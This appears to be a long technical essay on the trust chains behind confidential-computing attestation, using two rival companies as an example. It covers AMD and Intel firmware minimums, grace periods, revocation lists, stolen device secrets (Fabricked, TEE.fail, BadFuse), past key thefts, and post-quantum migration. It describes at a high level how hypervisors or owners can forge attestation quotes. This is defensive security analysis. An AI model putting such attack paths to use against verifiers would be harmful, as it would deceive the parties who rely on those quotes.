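With AMD, A's company sets the minimum versions itself. Fabricked, a flaw in SEV-SNP, shows how this works in practice.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that carries memory traffic between the parts of an AMD processor. According to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*), the motherboard firmware configures the network's routes whenever the server starts, and then has to make two calls to the Secure Processor to lock them. The cloud operator controls this firmware and can leave out the calls, so the routes stay open to change.

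The second weakness was in how the processor routed the Secure Processor's memory traffic. It applied the routing rules for hardware devices before those for ordinary memory. An attacker could therefore set a device rule that covered the memory where SEV-SNP keeps its table of page owners. When the Secure Processor tried to fill in the table, its writes never reached memory, yet it reported that SEV-SNP had started properly.

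Without a valid table, the hypervisor could read and write the memory of any protected virtual machine. Schlüter and colleagues switched on debugging in a virtual machine after it had passed attestation, which let the hypervisor decrypt its memory. They also forged attestation reports, so a malicious image passed as a trusted one. The attack worked every time and needed neither physical access nor any code inside the virtual machine. If B's company ran its own server, it could have used the attack against A without help.

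They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD disclosed it on 14 April 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the version of the SEV-SNP firmware that a verifier should require:

| Processor line | Minimum version | AMD released the fix |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | 29 | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 (Siena) and 9004 (Genoa) | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin) | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

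For Milan, AMD also tells verifiers to check a "mitigation bit", apparently a flag showing that the fix is active. AMD had no fix on the day of disclosure for the embedded version of Turin, which manufacturers build into other equipment.

AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and recorded an effect on integrity but none on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that lets the hypervisor read protected memory. AMD's summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", the generation on which Schlüter and colleagues confirmed the attack, though its table includes fixes for two older generations. A company that relied only on the score and summary to decide how urgently to act might have waited too long.

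Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the new firmware. A can check this itself, because B's quote contains the version numbers. If A's company had put the new minimums into its verifier on 14 April, A would have refused every unpatched machine from that day. If nobody at A's company read the bulletin, A would still be accepting them. Intel's default adopts the new minimums after 12 months, but an AMD verifier keeps the old ones until someone updates it.

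A and B can also disagree about an AMD quote if they set different minimum versions. No single number covers all of AMD's components, so their agreement would have to list a minimum for each component of each processor line, or specify who updates the list and how soon after a bulletin.

### Should verifiers allow a grace period?

A grace period is the time during which a verifier still accepts a machine that lacks a published fix. Intel's *Quote Verification Grace Periods*, last updated in August 2023, traces the practice to EPID, Intel's older SGX scheme, whose verifiers dealt with anonymous computers they did not manage. If Intel had marked unpatched computers as outdated on the day of disclosure, many people would have lost service before they could update.

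Large data centres can be slow to patch. A cloud operator may have to wait for each manufacturer's BIOS update and then restart thousands of servers, and a customer may have to change its own software as well. If B's company rents its server, it cannot install the fix itself, so strict enforcement would stop the deal, perhaps for weeks, although the company had done nothing wrong.

Beekman objects that attestation exists to protect customers from the operator, and a grace period lets the operator decide when to close a known hole. He also records that the gap between the editions of Intel's collateral grew from at most six weeks to six months with the March 2024 recovery, and to 12 months with the November 2024 recovery. His employer, Fortanix, sells confidential computing software and used the article to advertise its verifier. But Intel's documents support his main point, since Intel still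 gave the delay as six to eight weeks in 2023.

Fabricked further weakens the case for a long delay. AMD released fixes for its main server lines about four months before it disclosed the flaw, so a well-prepared operator could have finished patching before the disclosure. Intel also generally discloses a flaw only once a fix is available. Manufacturers still need some of that time to prepare and test their updates, which is a good reason to allow a few weeks of tolerance after disclosure, but not a year.

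Some grace period is reasonable between A and B, especially if they rent their servers. But Intel gives companies the longest one by default. Two rivals should use early collateral, or a recent evaluation number, and write down how much delay they will tolerate.

Intel provides several ways to keep accepting outdated machines for a time after a recovery. An operator can hold back new collateral from its cache, but only until the old copy expires, usually within 30 days, and this delays the change for every program that uses the cache. A verifier can instead read the date of the machine's patch level and set its own limit. One sample policy in *Platform TCB* accepts an outdated machine for seven months after that date, rather than seven months after the recovery that made it outdated. Under this policy, a server at the August 2025 level would have passed until around mid-March 2026, about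 a month after recovery 21. Companies that set such a limit should check which date it counts from.

### What recovery cannot repair

Recovery applies only to future quotes. If B's company had used Fabricked in January 2026 to read A's data, AMD's April bulletin would not have brought the data back. If A's company had saved the quotes, it could still find out which deals were at risk, because B's machine could not have reported a newer firmware version than the one it was running. A's company could then change any passwords or keys it had sent to those machines.

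Even for future quotes, recovery helps only if nobody has extracted the device secret. Raising the version number stops an attacker who stole only an older version's key, but not one who has the secret from which the chip derives the key for every version. Anyone who extracted that secret from B's processor, as Shen and Qin did from Milan chips, could sign quotes as a fully patched machine after each new recovery. AMD could fix the flaw that exposed the secret but could not replace the secret itself, which is built into the silicon, so A's verifier would have to stop accepting that chip.

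## Revocation: cancelling a chip whose key has leaked

A vendor revokes a chip's certificate to tell verifiers to stop accepting the chip. Revocation is easy to confuse with TCB recovery, because both make a verifier reject a machine it used to accept. TCB recovery withdraws a firmware version, so the owner can get the machine accepted again by installing what Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls the latest signed components. Patching does not reverse a revocation, because the vendor has withdrawn the key itself.

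| | TCB recovery | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor withdraws | A firmware version | A key, through its certificate |
| Machines affected | All that run the version | One machine, or all machines certified by a revoked authority |
| The owner's remedy | Install the fix | Get a new key if the design allows it, or replace the chip |
| Where a verifier finds out | Status tables or minimum versions | Revocation lists or live status checks |

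Intel's wording is confusing because "Revoked", one of the status values in its tables of acceptable versions, applies to every machine at a given patch level. To cancel one machine, Intel uses a revocation list.

### Revocation lists and live checks

A revocation list is a signed file. OPC Foundation's *Certificate Revocation List (CRL)*, part of an industrial communications standard, describes its contents as the serial numbers of certificates that an authority issued and that are no longer valid. Intel publishes three such lists. The root authority's list can cancel the certificates of the authorities below it, while the Platform CA and the Processor CA each list the PCK certificates they have revoked. Every list has a number, an issue date and the date of its next update.

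Cancelling one machine may take several entries on the revocation list, because Intel issues a separate PCK certificate for each version level. If the chip's root provisioning key has leaked, Intel has to revoke every certificate it has issued for that chip and refuse to issue more.

Caching delays revocation. Under Intel's 30-day limit on stored collateral, a verifier that fetched a revocation list the day before Intel added B's server could accept the server for another 29 days. As with the tables of acceptable versions, B's company could also supply an old list with its quote. A's verifier can guard against this by fetching the list itself and rejecting any list that is past its update date or has a lower number than one it has already seen.

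The delay can be longer on machines without an internet connection. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a guide from the confidential computing company Anjuna, has the operator load a copy of AMD's revocation list into the verifier by hand, so later revocations go undetected until the operator loads a newer copy.

A live status check, such as NVIDIA's, cuts the delay to about a day, or to almost nothing if the verifier sends its own nonce. The verifier also needs a rule for when the check fails. If the check runs from B's network, B's company can block it, so A's verifier has to reject the chip when no answer arrives.

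### Intel and the TEE.fail bot

Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand, can obtain the PCK of a fully patched Intel machine. They used the key to sign quotes for software that ran without any protection, and the quotes passed verification with the status UpToDate. A forger with one such key can produce any number of false quotes on any computer.

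According to CyberInsider, Chuang and colleagues reported their attack to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025. Intel's notice *TEE.fail*, published on 28 October 2025, stated that the study did not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so machines already in use cannot be fixed.

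They also built a bot that created fake quotes with a genuine SGX key. In response, Intel did update its revocation lists in November, and it asked everyone who runs a verifier to replace any copy older than 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the public disclosure. The notice mentions only the Platform CA's list, so the key presumably came from a server that this authority had certified.

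Intel also warned about a sample verification tool that came with the bot. The tool used a stored copy of the old list, so it would keep accepting the bot's quotes. Intel gave no date when this would stop, which suggests that the tool does not enforce the list's expiry. A real verifier that worked the same way would miss any later revocation.

Intel's response shows that revocation can work within two weeks when the misuse is public. Intel needed to know which certificate to cancel, and the bot's quotes identified it. Other keys obtained the same way remained valid, and a thief who wanted to deceive A would not reveal the theft through a public bot.

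A TCB recovery could not have invalidated the bot's key at the time, because a key can be extracted this way even from a fully patched machine. A later recovery might invalidate it by raising the microcode's version number, which gives the machine a new PCK. Any verifier that requires the new version will then reject the stolen key. A recovery that replaces only the TDX Module does not help, because the PCK stays the same and a forger can write the new module's version number into the quote.

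### The device secret in AMD's Milan chips

TCB recovery doesn't help once somebody has a Milan chip's device secret, because the VCEK for every firmware version can be derived from it. Until 2026, researchers had needed physical access to extract the secret, but that year Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC 7413 with software alone. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an owner who controls all the host's software, so their attack falls within AMD's threat model. If B's company owned a Milan server, it could probably extract the secret and sign quotes for whatever firmware version A demanded.

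The attack has two steps, which Shen and Qin reported separately:

- On 6 January 2026 they reported the first, MilanLaunchy, which runs unauthorised code on the Secure Processor. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 24 February, and later until 12 May because it also affected a line of workstation processors.
- On 8 April they reported the second, BadFuse, which recovers the secret.
- On 29 April AMD replied about BadFuse. Its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket".
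- On 12 May AMD published a bulletin on MilanLaunchy. The paper followed a day later, and Shen and Qin also released code for the complete attack.

AMD reasoned that BadFuse needs MilanLaunchy first, and that MilanLaunchy relies on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's May bulletin, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), likewise calls the problem a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on newer firmware.

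The fix is a poor reason to do nothing, because the owner chooses the firmware. The boot ROM of a Milan chip cannot refuse old versions, so B's company could reinstall one from before the fix, extract the secret and update again. A customer who read only the bulletin would conclude that a fully patched Milan server is safe, but the attacker can forge a quote that appears to come from one.

AMD does not seem to have published anything about the secret since then or revoked any certificate because of it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August, thanks Shen for a report, but the flaw it describes requires physical access and appears to be a different one. AMD had released most of the fixes for that flaw in late 2025, before Shen and Qin reported BadFuse. On Milan, AMD left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier has to check a separate flag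 for the fix, and someone with the chip's secret could set that flag in a forged quote.

AMD probably cannot revoke a single chip. According to AMD's specification, every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero, so a list that identifies certificates by serial number cannot single one out. In addition, the root key signs the list, whereas the AMD SEV Key issues the VCEK certificates. The list can therefore probably cancel the SEV Key, and with it every chip of a generation, but not B's chip alone. A's verifier probably won't find B's chip on AMD's list even if AMD knows that the chip's key has leaked.

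AMD could instead tell its Key Distribution Service to stop issuing certificates for a chip whose key has leaked, but anyone who had already saved one could keep using it for up to seven years. As long as the service keeps issuing certificates, expiry does not limit a thief, because each request produces a new one valid for another seven years. AMD could also give each certificate its own serial number, but that would help only if verifiers rejected the old certificates, which all have serial number zero.

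Shen and Qin propose changes to the boot ROM and to the hardware that protects the secret, but these changes would have to wait for new chips. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so Genoa and Turin may be unaffected.

A's company can do some of AMD's revocation work itself by keeping its own list of chips to refuse. This works because each quote signed with a VCEK contains the chip identifier, and someone with one chip's secret cannot sign as a different chip. But any Milan owner could have extracted their chip's secret without anybody noticing, so A's company should refuse quotes from Milan servers that B's company controls.

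### A wrapping key for Gemini Lake

In 2026, Intel faced a leak affecting all of Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost Celeron and Pentium Silver processors with SGX. Ermolov had earlier extracted device secrets from the same family, a result he announced in August 2024. Mithril Security judged in a company blog post, *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*, that SGX remained secure because of its layered design and that customers needed no remedy.

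On 31 March 2026 a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies, where Ermolov worked, announced that he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) explained on 8 April that this key decrypts the device-specific SGX key. If all Gemini Lake chips share one wrapping key, as the name suggests, the encryption no longer protects the SGX key in any of them. An attacker would still need the encrypted SGX key from each chip. According to Intel, the researcher had physical access to unpatched machines with the wrong factory settings.

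Revoking one certificate would not solve this, because nobody knows which chips an attacker has decrypted. Intel wrote that its certification service would refer to an updated security advisory for the affected processors, so that a verifier could see the problem in the collateral for that model. It did not announce a revocation. Intel thus treated the leaked key like a firmware flaw, although owners cannot patch a wrapping key. It had already ended baseline servicing for one of the two affected versions.

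Intel stated that TDX is unaffected, so a deal between two virtual machines on Xeon servers is not at risk. A company that accepts SGX quotes has more reason to worry, because a cheap Celeron's certificate leads to the same Intel root as a server's. Each PCK certificate contains a code for the processor model, which A's verifier can use to accept only the server models named in the agreement.

### What the vendors exclude

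A vendor's threat model describes the attacks that a product should withstand. AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not fixing another physical attack. Intel had taken the same position on two earlier physical attacks against its third-generation Xeon processors.

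The vendors have a reasonable case, because they sell these processors mainly for data centres with guards and locked rooms, and blocking a determined attacker with tools would reduce memory capacity or speed. But Chuang and colleagues observe that many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. Several blockchain networks let anybody join with a valid quote, wherever the machine was. A would make the same mistake by accepting a quote from a server in B's own building.

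Because of this exclusion, A cannot rely on the vendor's status information to warn it of a physical attack. Intel issues no fix and so has no new version to enforce, which means a machine can stay UpToDate after someone has extracted its key this way. Vendors sometimes do more than they promise. Intel revoked the bot's key, and AMD described the August fixes as an extra defence against an attack outside its threat model. But neither vendor has promised to do so again.

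### Keys that nobody knows are stolen

A vendor can revoke a leaked key only if it knows about the leak. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a key to report it, but A would have little to report, because a forged quote verifies just like a genuine one. Intel received quotes under its old EPID service, but A's own verifier does not send them to Intel, so Intel cannot notice that one key is signing in two places.

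The theft may also have happened long before the deal. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could copy a processor's PCK months or years before it is installed, for example before selling it second-hand. The new owner's server would work normally and have a good status. Elod asked which recovery steps Intel supports, how long they take, and whether inspecting the machine and then locking it away would be enough. The question had no replies as of November 2025.

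Inspection alone would not be enough, because someone can copy a key without leaving a trace. On a Xeon Scalable server, the owner can also perform an SGX factory reset, which replaces the platform keys and gives the machine a PCK that the previous owner never saw. If the owner does this after moving the server to a secure room, a previously copied PCK no longer matches the machine. This remedy does not work for AMD chips or for chips whose PCK comes straight from their fuses.

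Even a successful reset does not cancel the old key. The old PCK certificate stays valid for about seven years unless Intel revokes it, so a thief could still sign quotes under the server's old identity. This would fool A unless A knew which identity to expect.

### Short lists of known machines and physical custody

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users keep a list of particular processors they know to be in secure places, and accept only those. A thief with one chip's key can impersonate only that chip, so a key stolen from a machine that isn't on the list fails, even if nobody has discovered the theft. Users can also remove a machine from the list with immediate effect, without waiting for the vendor. Such lists are laborious for big networks, but A and B need only two entries.

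The list is only as reliable as the evidence for each entry. If B's server is in B's building, listing it does not stop B's company from taking the key. A third party must have custody of the machine, and A needs proof of that. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a post by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, compares the forms of proof. AWS and Azure sign statements that a virtual machine runs in their clouds. At the time of the post, Google did not sign one for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines, although it was reportedly working on something similar, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a quote that appeared to come from Google's data centre.

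An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to data centres to confirm who controls each machine. Only this basic level of its scheme was operating, and the public could not yet search its register. Somebody has to check each processor, which is slow for a large network but manageable for two servers.

Intel has proposed a more formal method in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (2026), an Internet-Draft by its engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney. The company that owns a server, or a party acting for it, signs a statement linking the server's platform identity to the owner's name. A's verifier compares the identity in the statement with the one in B's certificate. Intel does not sign these statements, so A's company has to decide separately whose signature to trust.

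The draft provides no way to revoke an individual statement. It recommends a factory reset when a server changes hands, because the machine then gets a new identity and the old statement no longer applies to it. But a thief who copied the old PCK could still present the old certificate and statement, and both would verify until one of them expired or Intel revoked the certificate. Intel's tool gives a statement a five-year lifetime by default, although the draft advises issuers to keep it short. A and B could ask the data centre for a statement that lasts only as long as their deal.

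The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the physical attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. One reader asked whether this meant giving up on TEEs and trusting the big cloud companies. The engineer replied that only physical custody closes the gap left by current chips, and conceded that a cloud company may have to obey its government.

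The reader's objection is partly right, because custody brings back some of the trust in the operator that TEEs were supposed to remove. But a cheating operator would have to send someone to tamper with the hardware, rather than read the memory from an administrator's screen. That is an improvement for two rivals if the operator has no stake in their deal.

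## Theft of a vendor's keys and failure of its signature scheme

Revocation works because verifiers still trust the key that signs the revocation list. A thief with the vendor's root key could sign both certificates and revocation lists. The result would be much the same if someone found a way to calculate private keys from public ones, since anyone can download the root certificate, which contains the vendor's public key.

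Nobody seems to have publicly reported the theft of an attestation root key, or of a store of device secrets, from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Asad and colleagues write that a failure of AMD's trust anchor is not "merely hypothetical", but their example is a secret that researchers extracted from individual chips. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a thief who used a root key sparingly would leave behind only valid signatures.

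### What a thief could do with each control

| What the thief has | What it allows | Could A notice? | Machines affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate key | Certifying a chip that does not exist | Only if A knew B's device key already | All that depend on the stolen key | New certificates, and a new root in every verifier if the thief has the root key |
| Device secrets | Calculating a real chip's key and signing as that chip | Hardly ever | Every chip in the stolen store | New silicon if the secret is in fuses |
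| A firmware approval key | Making a real chip run firmware that lies | Sometimes, if the quote contains a hash of the firmware | Every chip that accepts the key, though someone must install the firmware on each | New firmware, or new silicon if the key is in the boot ROM |
| A status key | Passing off old firmware or a revoked chip as good | Yes, if A compares its data with other people's | All whose status the key covers | A new certificate for the status key |

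The damage from a stolen certificate key depends on the key's place in the chain, and it would be widest with Intel's single root. If the thief has only an intermediate key, the vendor can revoke it and verifiers can keep their trust anchor, but every genuine chip below that key needs a new certificate. AMD could probably replace its certificates quickly, because it makes them on request. NVIDIA would have more trouble, because the verifier gets the device certificate from the GPU itself.

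Milan's root key would be worse to lose, because the boot ROM checks firmware against the same key. AMD could give verifiers a new root, but it could not change the ROM, so the thief could go on signing firmware for Milan chips.

Some device secrets, such as the platform keys of a Xeon Scalable server, can be replaced, and AMD could presumably give a cloud company a new VLEK seed.

Harmful firmware would be hardest to notice on AMD chips, because AMD quotes identify firmware by version number. An Intel quote contains a hash of the TDX Module, which A could compare with a published release, but it identifies the microcode only by version number. On an NVIDIA GPU, a thief would also need the key that signs NVIDIA's lists of good hashes, because otherwise the firmware's hashes would not match those lists.

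A thief with only a status key could not forge a quote but could sign a table that rated old firmware as up to date. B's company could then exploit a flaw that Intel had fixed long before. Intel publishes its tables and revocation lists for anyone to download, so A could compare its copy with somebody else's to check for a forgery.

### Four thefts at other companies

Thefts of keys and secrets elsewhere give some idea of how long discovery takes and what repair costs. None of the four involved attestation.

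RSA Security sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about once a minute. RSA calculated each token's codes from a secret seed and kept copies of the seeds, much as AMD keeps device secrets. In March 2011 its staff caught intruders in its network, and on 17 March RSA announced that they had taken information about SecurID, without explaining what. In late May the defence company Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its own network, and on 6 June RSA confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen information. RSA then offered to replace tokens, almost 12 weeks after its first announcement. About 40 million tokens were in use, and RSA's parent company, EMC, put the cost at $66 million. The repair required new hardware, as it would for fused secrets.

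DigiNotar was a Dutch certification authority that certified the identity of websites. Intruders issued their first false certificate on 10 July 2011. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not disclose the breach. It missed one for Google's sites, which someone used to spy on internet users in Iran. In late August an Iranian user's Chrome browser rejected the certificate, because Google had built a list of its sites' genuine keys into Chrome.

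The security firm Fox-IT investigated, counted 531 false certificates and found traces of others that it could not identify. Because the unidentified certificates could not be revoked one by one, browser makers removed DigiNotar's root. The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for its own websites, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. The intruders apparently never copied the signing keys out of the hardware security modules. They issued the false certificates by controlling the computers that sent signing requests to the modules.

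In 2023, a ransomware gang leaked firmware keys stolen from the computer maker MSI. Intel's Boot Guard makes a processor check the first firmware it loads against a key that the computer's manufacturer chose. The manufacturer burns a hash of that key into fuses. MSI confirmed the attack in April, and the gang published stolen files in May. The security company Binarly found Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products among them. The keys belonged to MSI, not Intel, and play no part in SGX or TDX attestation. But MSI could not change the fuses in computers it had already sold, so the stolen keys remain useful to attackers for as long as people use those computers.

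From mid-May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at about 22 organisations. The US State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June because it had paid for detailed logs of who read its mailboxes. Microsoft finished replacing the key two weeks later. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it by 2021. It was meant for consumer accounts and worked on government email only because of a separate flaw in Microsoft's checks.

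In the RSA, DigiNotar and Microsoft cases, outsiders discovered the misuse because they had a reference to check against, such as Chrome's list or the State Department's logs. A's company would have no such reference unless it had prepared one. If a forger tricked A into sending confidential data to the wrong computer, B's genuine server would have no record of it. The nearest equivalent of Chrome's list is a short list of known processors. It protects against invented chips, but not against a thief who can calculate a listed chip's key.

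### When the signature check fails: AMD's microcode flaw

A flaw in signature checking can have the same effect as theft of the signing key. AMD's processors are supposed to load only microcode that AMD has signed, but researchers at Google found that they could make the processors accept microcode of their own without AMD's private key.

To check a signature, a chip first hashes the signed data. According to Google's disclosure, reproduced in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), AMD used a function for this step that was designed for another purpose and was secure only while its key stayed secret. Every chip needs the same key to check the same microcode, so an attacker who learned the key from one chip could bypass the check on all the others. AMD used the same key from the first Zen processors until at least Zen 4.

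The flaw let anyone with administrator access to an affected server approve firmware, which is one of AMD's controls. B's company would have that access on its own machine. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and said it could cause the loss of SEV protection (bulletin AMD-SB-3019).

Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD gave customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report. News of the flaw had partly leaked in January, when the computer maker ASUS listed the fix on a public download page. One of Google's researchers complained that this was his first chance to see the fix.

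AMD could repair the chips with an update because the Secure Processor starts before the main cores, so the update can install a sound signature check before those cores load microcode. The update also raised the version number of the SEV-SNP firmware, so A's verifier could require at least version 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa. Both minimums have since risen because of Fabricked. The first two EPYC generations also got new microcode, but they lack SEV-SNP, so A could not use an SNP quote to confirm the fix on them.

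AMD added its Zen 5 processors to the list of affected products only on 7 April 2025, and its bulletin gave April as the target date for Turin's fix. A company that read the bulletin in February might therefore have moved its work to Turin for safety and ended up on chips that had the flaw but no released fix.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

AMD used cryptography incorrectly. The underlying mathematics can also turn out to be weaker than people believed, a flaw that no vendor can patch.

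On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had independently found flaws in cryptography used to protect the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

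That points towards the older public-key algorithms, RSA and elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported the investor Nic Carter's guess that a laboratory might have found a faster way to factor large numbers or compute discrete logarithms, the problems on which the security of RSA and elliptic curves depends. Nobody has confirmed this. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys. If that is right, AMD's 4,096-bit keys should also be safe from them.

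The attestation chains use the following algorithms:

| Chain | Certificates | Quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | ECDSA on P-256 | ECDSA on P-256 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | RSA with 4,096-bit keys | ECDSA on P-384 |
| NVIDIA GPUs | ECDSA on P-384 | ECDSA on P-384 |
| AWS Nitro | ECDSA on P-384 | ECDSA on P-384 |
| Arm CCA processors | Not announced for commercial chips | Not announced for commercial chips |

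It is not publicly known whether the announced weaknesses affect any of these chains. Attackers who could break ECDSA on P-256 would need to calculate only the private key of Intel's root to forge everything below it. If they could break P-384 but not RSA, AMD's root and intermediate keys would remain secure, and they would have to calculate each device's private key separately from the public key in its certificate. That would still be enough to deceive A, who deals with only one chip, even if A had saved a copy of B's key, because the key would match.

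A later break would not change the fact that a quote A checked during a deal in 2025 was good evidence then. But the quote would lose its value in a later dispute, because anyone could have fabricated it after the break.

### Moving the chains to new algorithms

The NSA's advisory covers US national security systems, but the steps apply to any chain of signatures. Organisations need new certification authorities and roots of trust, then have to reissue certificates and sign their firmware again, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The NSA also tells them to plan for replacing hardware, warning that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" (quoted in The Block).

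The root in the verifier is the easiest part of attestation to replace, because it is only data in a program. Intel (2026) builds its root's public key into its verification library, so a new root would need a new release that everyone who runs a verifier would have to install. Verifiers would also have to stop accepting the old root, or an attacker who had broken it could keep using it. The library's March 2026 release notes list no post-quantum signatures.

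The chip then has to sign with the new algorithm. Intel's quoting enclave is software, and AMD's quotes come from the Secure Processor's firmware, so updates might be enough. Both companies derive device keys from fused secrets with one-way functions, which weaknesses in public-key algorithms would not affect. In principle, the chip could derive a post-quantum key from the same secret, and the vendor could use its own copy of the secret to calculate the public key and then certify it. If NVIDIA kept no copies, its GPUs would have to sign their new keys with the old ones, which is safe only until somebody breaks the old algorithm. Copies of device secrets are dangerous if stolen, but they would make this repair easier.

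The formats would have to change too. A signature with ML-DSA-87, the post-quantum algorithm the NSA specifies for general use, is 4,627 bytes, roughly four times the size of a whole AMD quote today.

Vendors cannot change a firmware check in the boot ROM, so they have started the move to quantum-resistant signatures with new chips. Intel's Xeon 6 processors with performance cores already use such signatures to check microcode. Intel (2026) promises post-quantum algorithms "across the full stack" of all new platforms by 2030, and Intel's *Securing the Future* repeats the commitment. Neither document gives a date for replacing the SGX Root CA, whose certificate is valid until the end of 2049.

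AMD lists post-quantum support for the EPYC 9006 series as "LMS only". LMS is a signature scheme built from hash functions, and a signer must never reuse a one-time key. That suits a vendor that signs a few firmware releases a year, but not a chip that signs quotes constantly. Stern (2026) lists LMS as NSA-approved for software and firmware, and ML-DSA-87 for general signatures. So the new EPYC chips probably check firmware with LMS and still sign quotes with ECDSA.

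NVIDIA does not seem to have published a date for its GPU chain, and the makers of CCA processors have not even announced their current chain. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, added ML-DSA to its standard for Trusted Platform Modules, which are separate security chips found in many computers. Vendors could use these modules for parts of a server, but doing so would not change the CPU or GPU chains.

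Outside pressure may speed up the move to quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order moved the deadline for the wider federal government from 2035 to 2030. He also reports that Anthropic published research that week which weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though not enough for a practical attack. OpenAI and Anthropic say their December findings are unrelated to that research.

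Still, a vendor choosing a root for the next 20 years has reason not to depend on ML-DSA alone. A root key signs very few certificates, so the vendor could give it a hash-based scheme, whose security depends only on the hash function, and use ML-DSA for the device keys. If ML-DSA later failed, the vendor could certify new device keys under the same root, provided the chips could sign with another scheme.

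### Is one vendor a well-defined risk or a concentrated one?

Asad and colleagues call trust in AMD "a much smaller attack surface" than trust in a cloud operator's whole organisation. The case for this view is fairly good. A's company can write down what it relies on AMD for, and it has to trust few people and machines. The DigiNotar breach did so much damage partly because browsers accepted hundreds of authorities, any of which could issue a certificate for Google. A's verifier accepts only AMD's signatures for AMD chips, and a root key that signs only a handful of certificates can stay offline.

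The objection is that one vendor's failure could make many deals fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 deals has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If the risks are independent, about one deal fails each year. If all 100 depend on one vendor with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing its keys, usually none fails, but about once a century all of them could. The average loss is the same, but the companies could absorb one failed deal far more easily than 100. The chance of theft probably also rises with the number of deals, because the keys become worth more to a thief.

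Both views treat the vendor's keys as all alike. A vendor can keep its root key offline and replace it in verifiers after a theft, though at great inconvenience. The device secrets are a worse problem because AMD and Intel have to use them to issue certificates, so neither company can keep everything offline. Their hardware security modules would make the secrets difficult to copy, but DigiNotar's intruders issued fraudulent certificates without needing to copy keys. If someone did steal a store of fused secrets, A would have no way to notice, and the vendor could repair the damage only with new chips.

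Relying on a single vendor is therefore reasonable for deals that A's company could afford to lose together, but becomes less reasonable as their total value grows. The company can limit the damage by capping the value of the data and payments that depend on one vendor's quotes at any time. It should also ask how a vendor protects device secrets before asking about the root key.

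## Governments that compel a chip vendor

A thief has to break into a vendor to misuse its keys, but a government may only have to give an order. That possibility supports an argument with four premises:

1. A vendor can produce a forged attestation for one chosen target.
2. A state with jurisdiction over the vendor can order or induce it to do so.
3. The vendor would comply and stay silent.
4. The target would not notice.

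If all four premises hold, A's checks give it no assurance against that state. No forced forgery is on public record, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, because under premises 3 and 4 no public record would be expected either way.

### Premise 1: a forgery for one target

AMD could sign as any SEV-SNP chip and Intel as some of its chips, and every vendor can approve dishonest firmware.

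*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that anyone could use firmware against a single victim. The paper describes a system that tests a company's secret AI model on an evaluator's secret questions inside a TEE. It acknowledges that users have to trust the vendor's closed firmware, but argues that a cloud operator cannot use the firmware to target anyone because it is "identical for every user of the hardware".

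The chip refuses firmware without the vendor's signature, which limits the operator but not the vendor. A vendor that has a chip's device secret can sign a false quote on its own computers without changing anyone's firmware. It could also sign a special build that runs only on that chip. If AMD, for example, gave such a build the usual version number, the quote would look normal.

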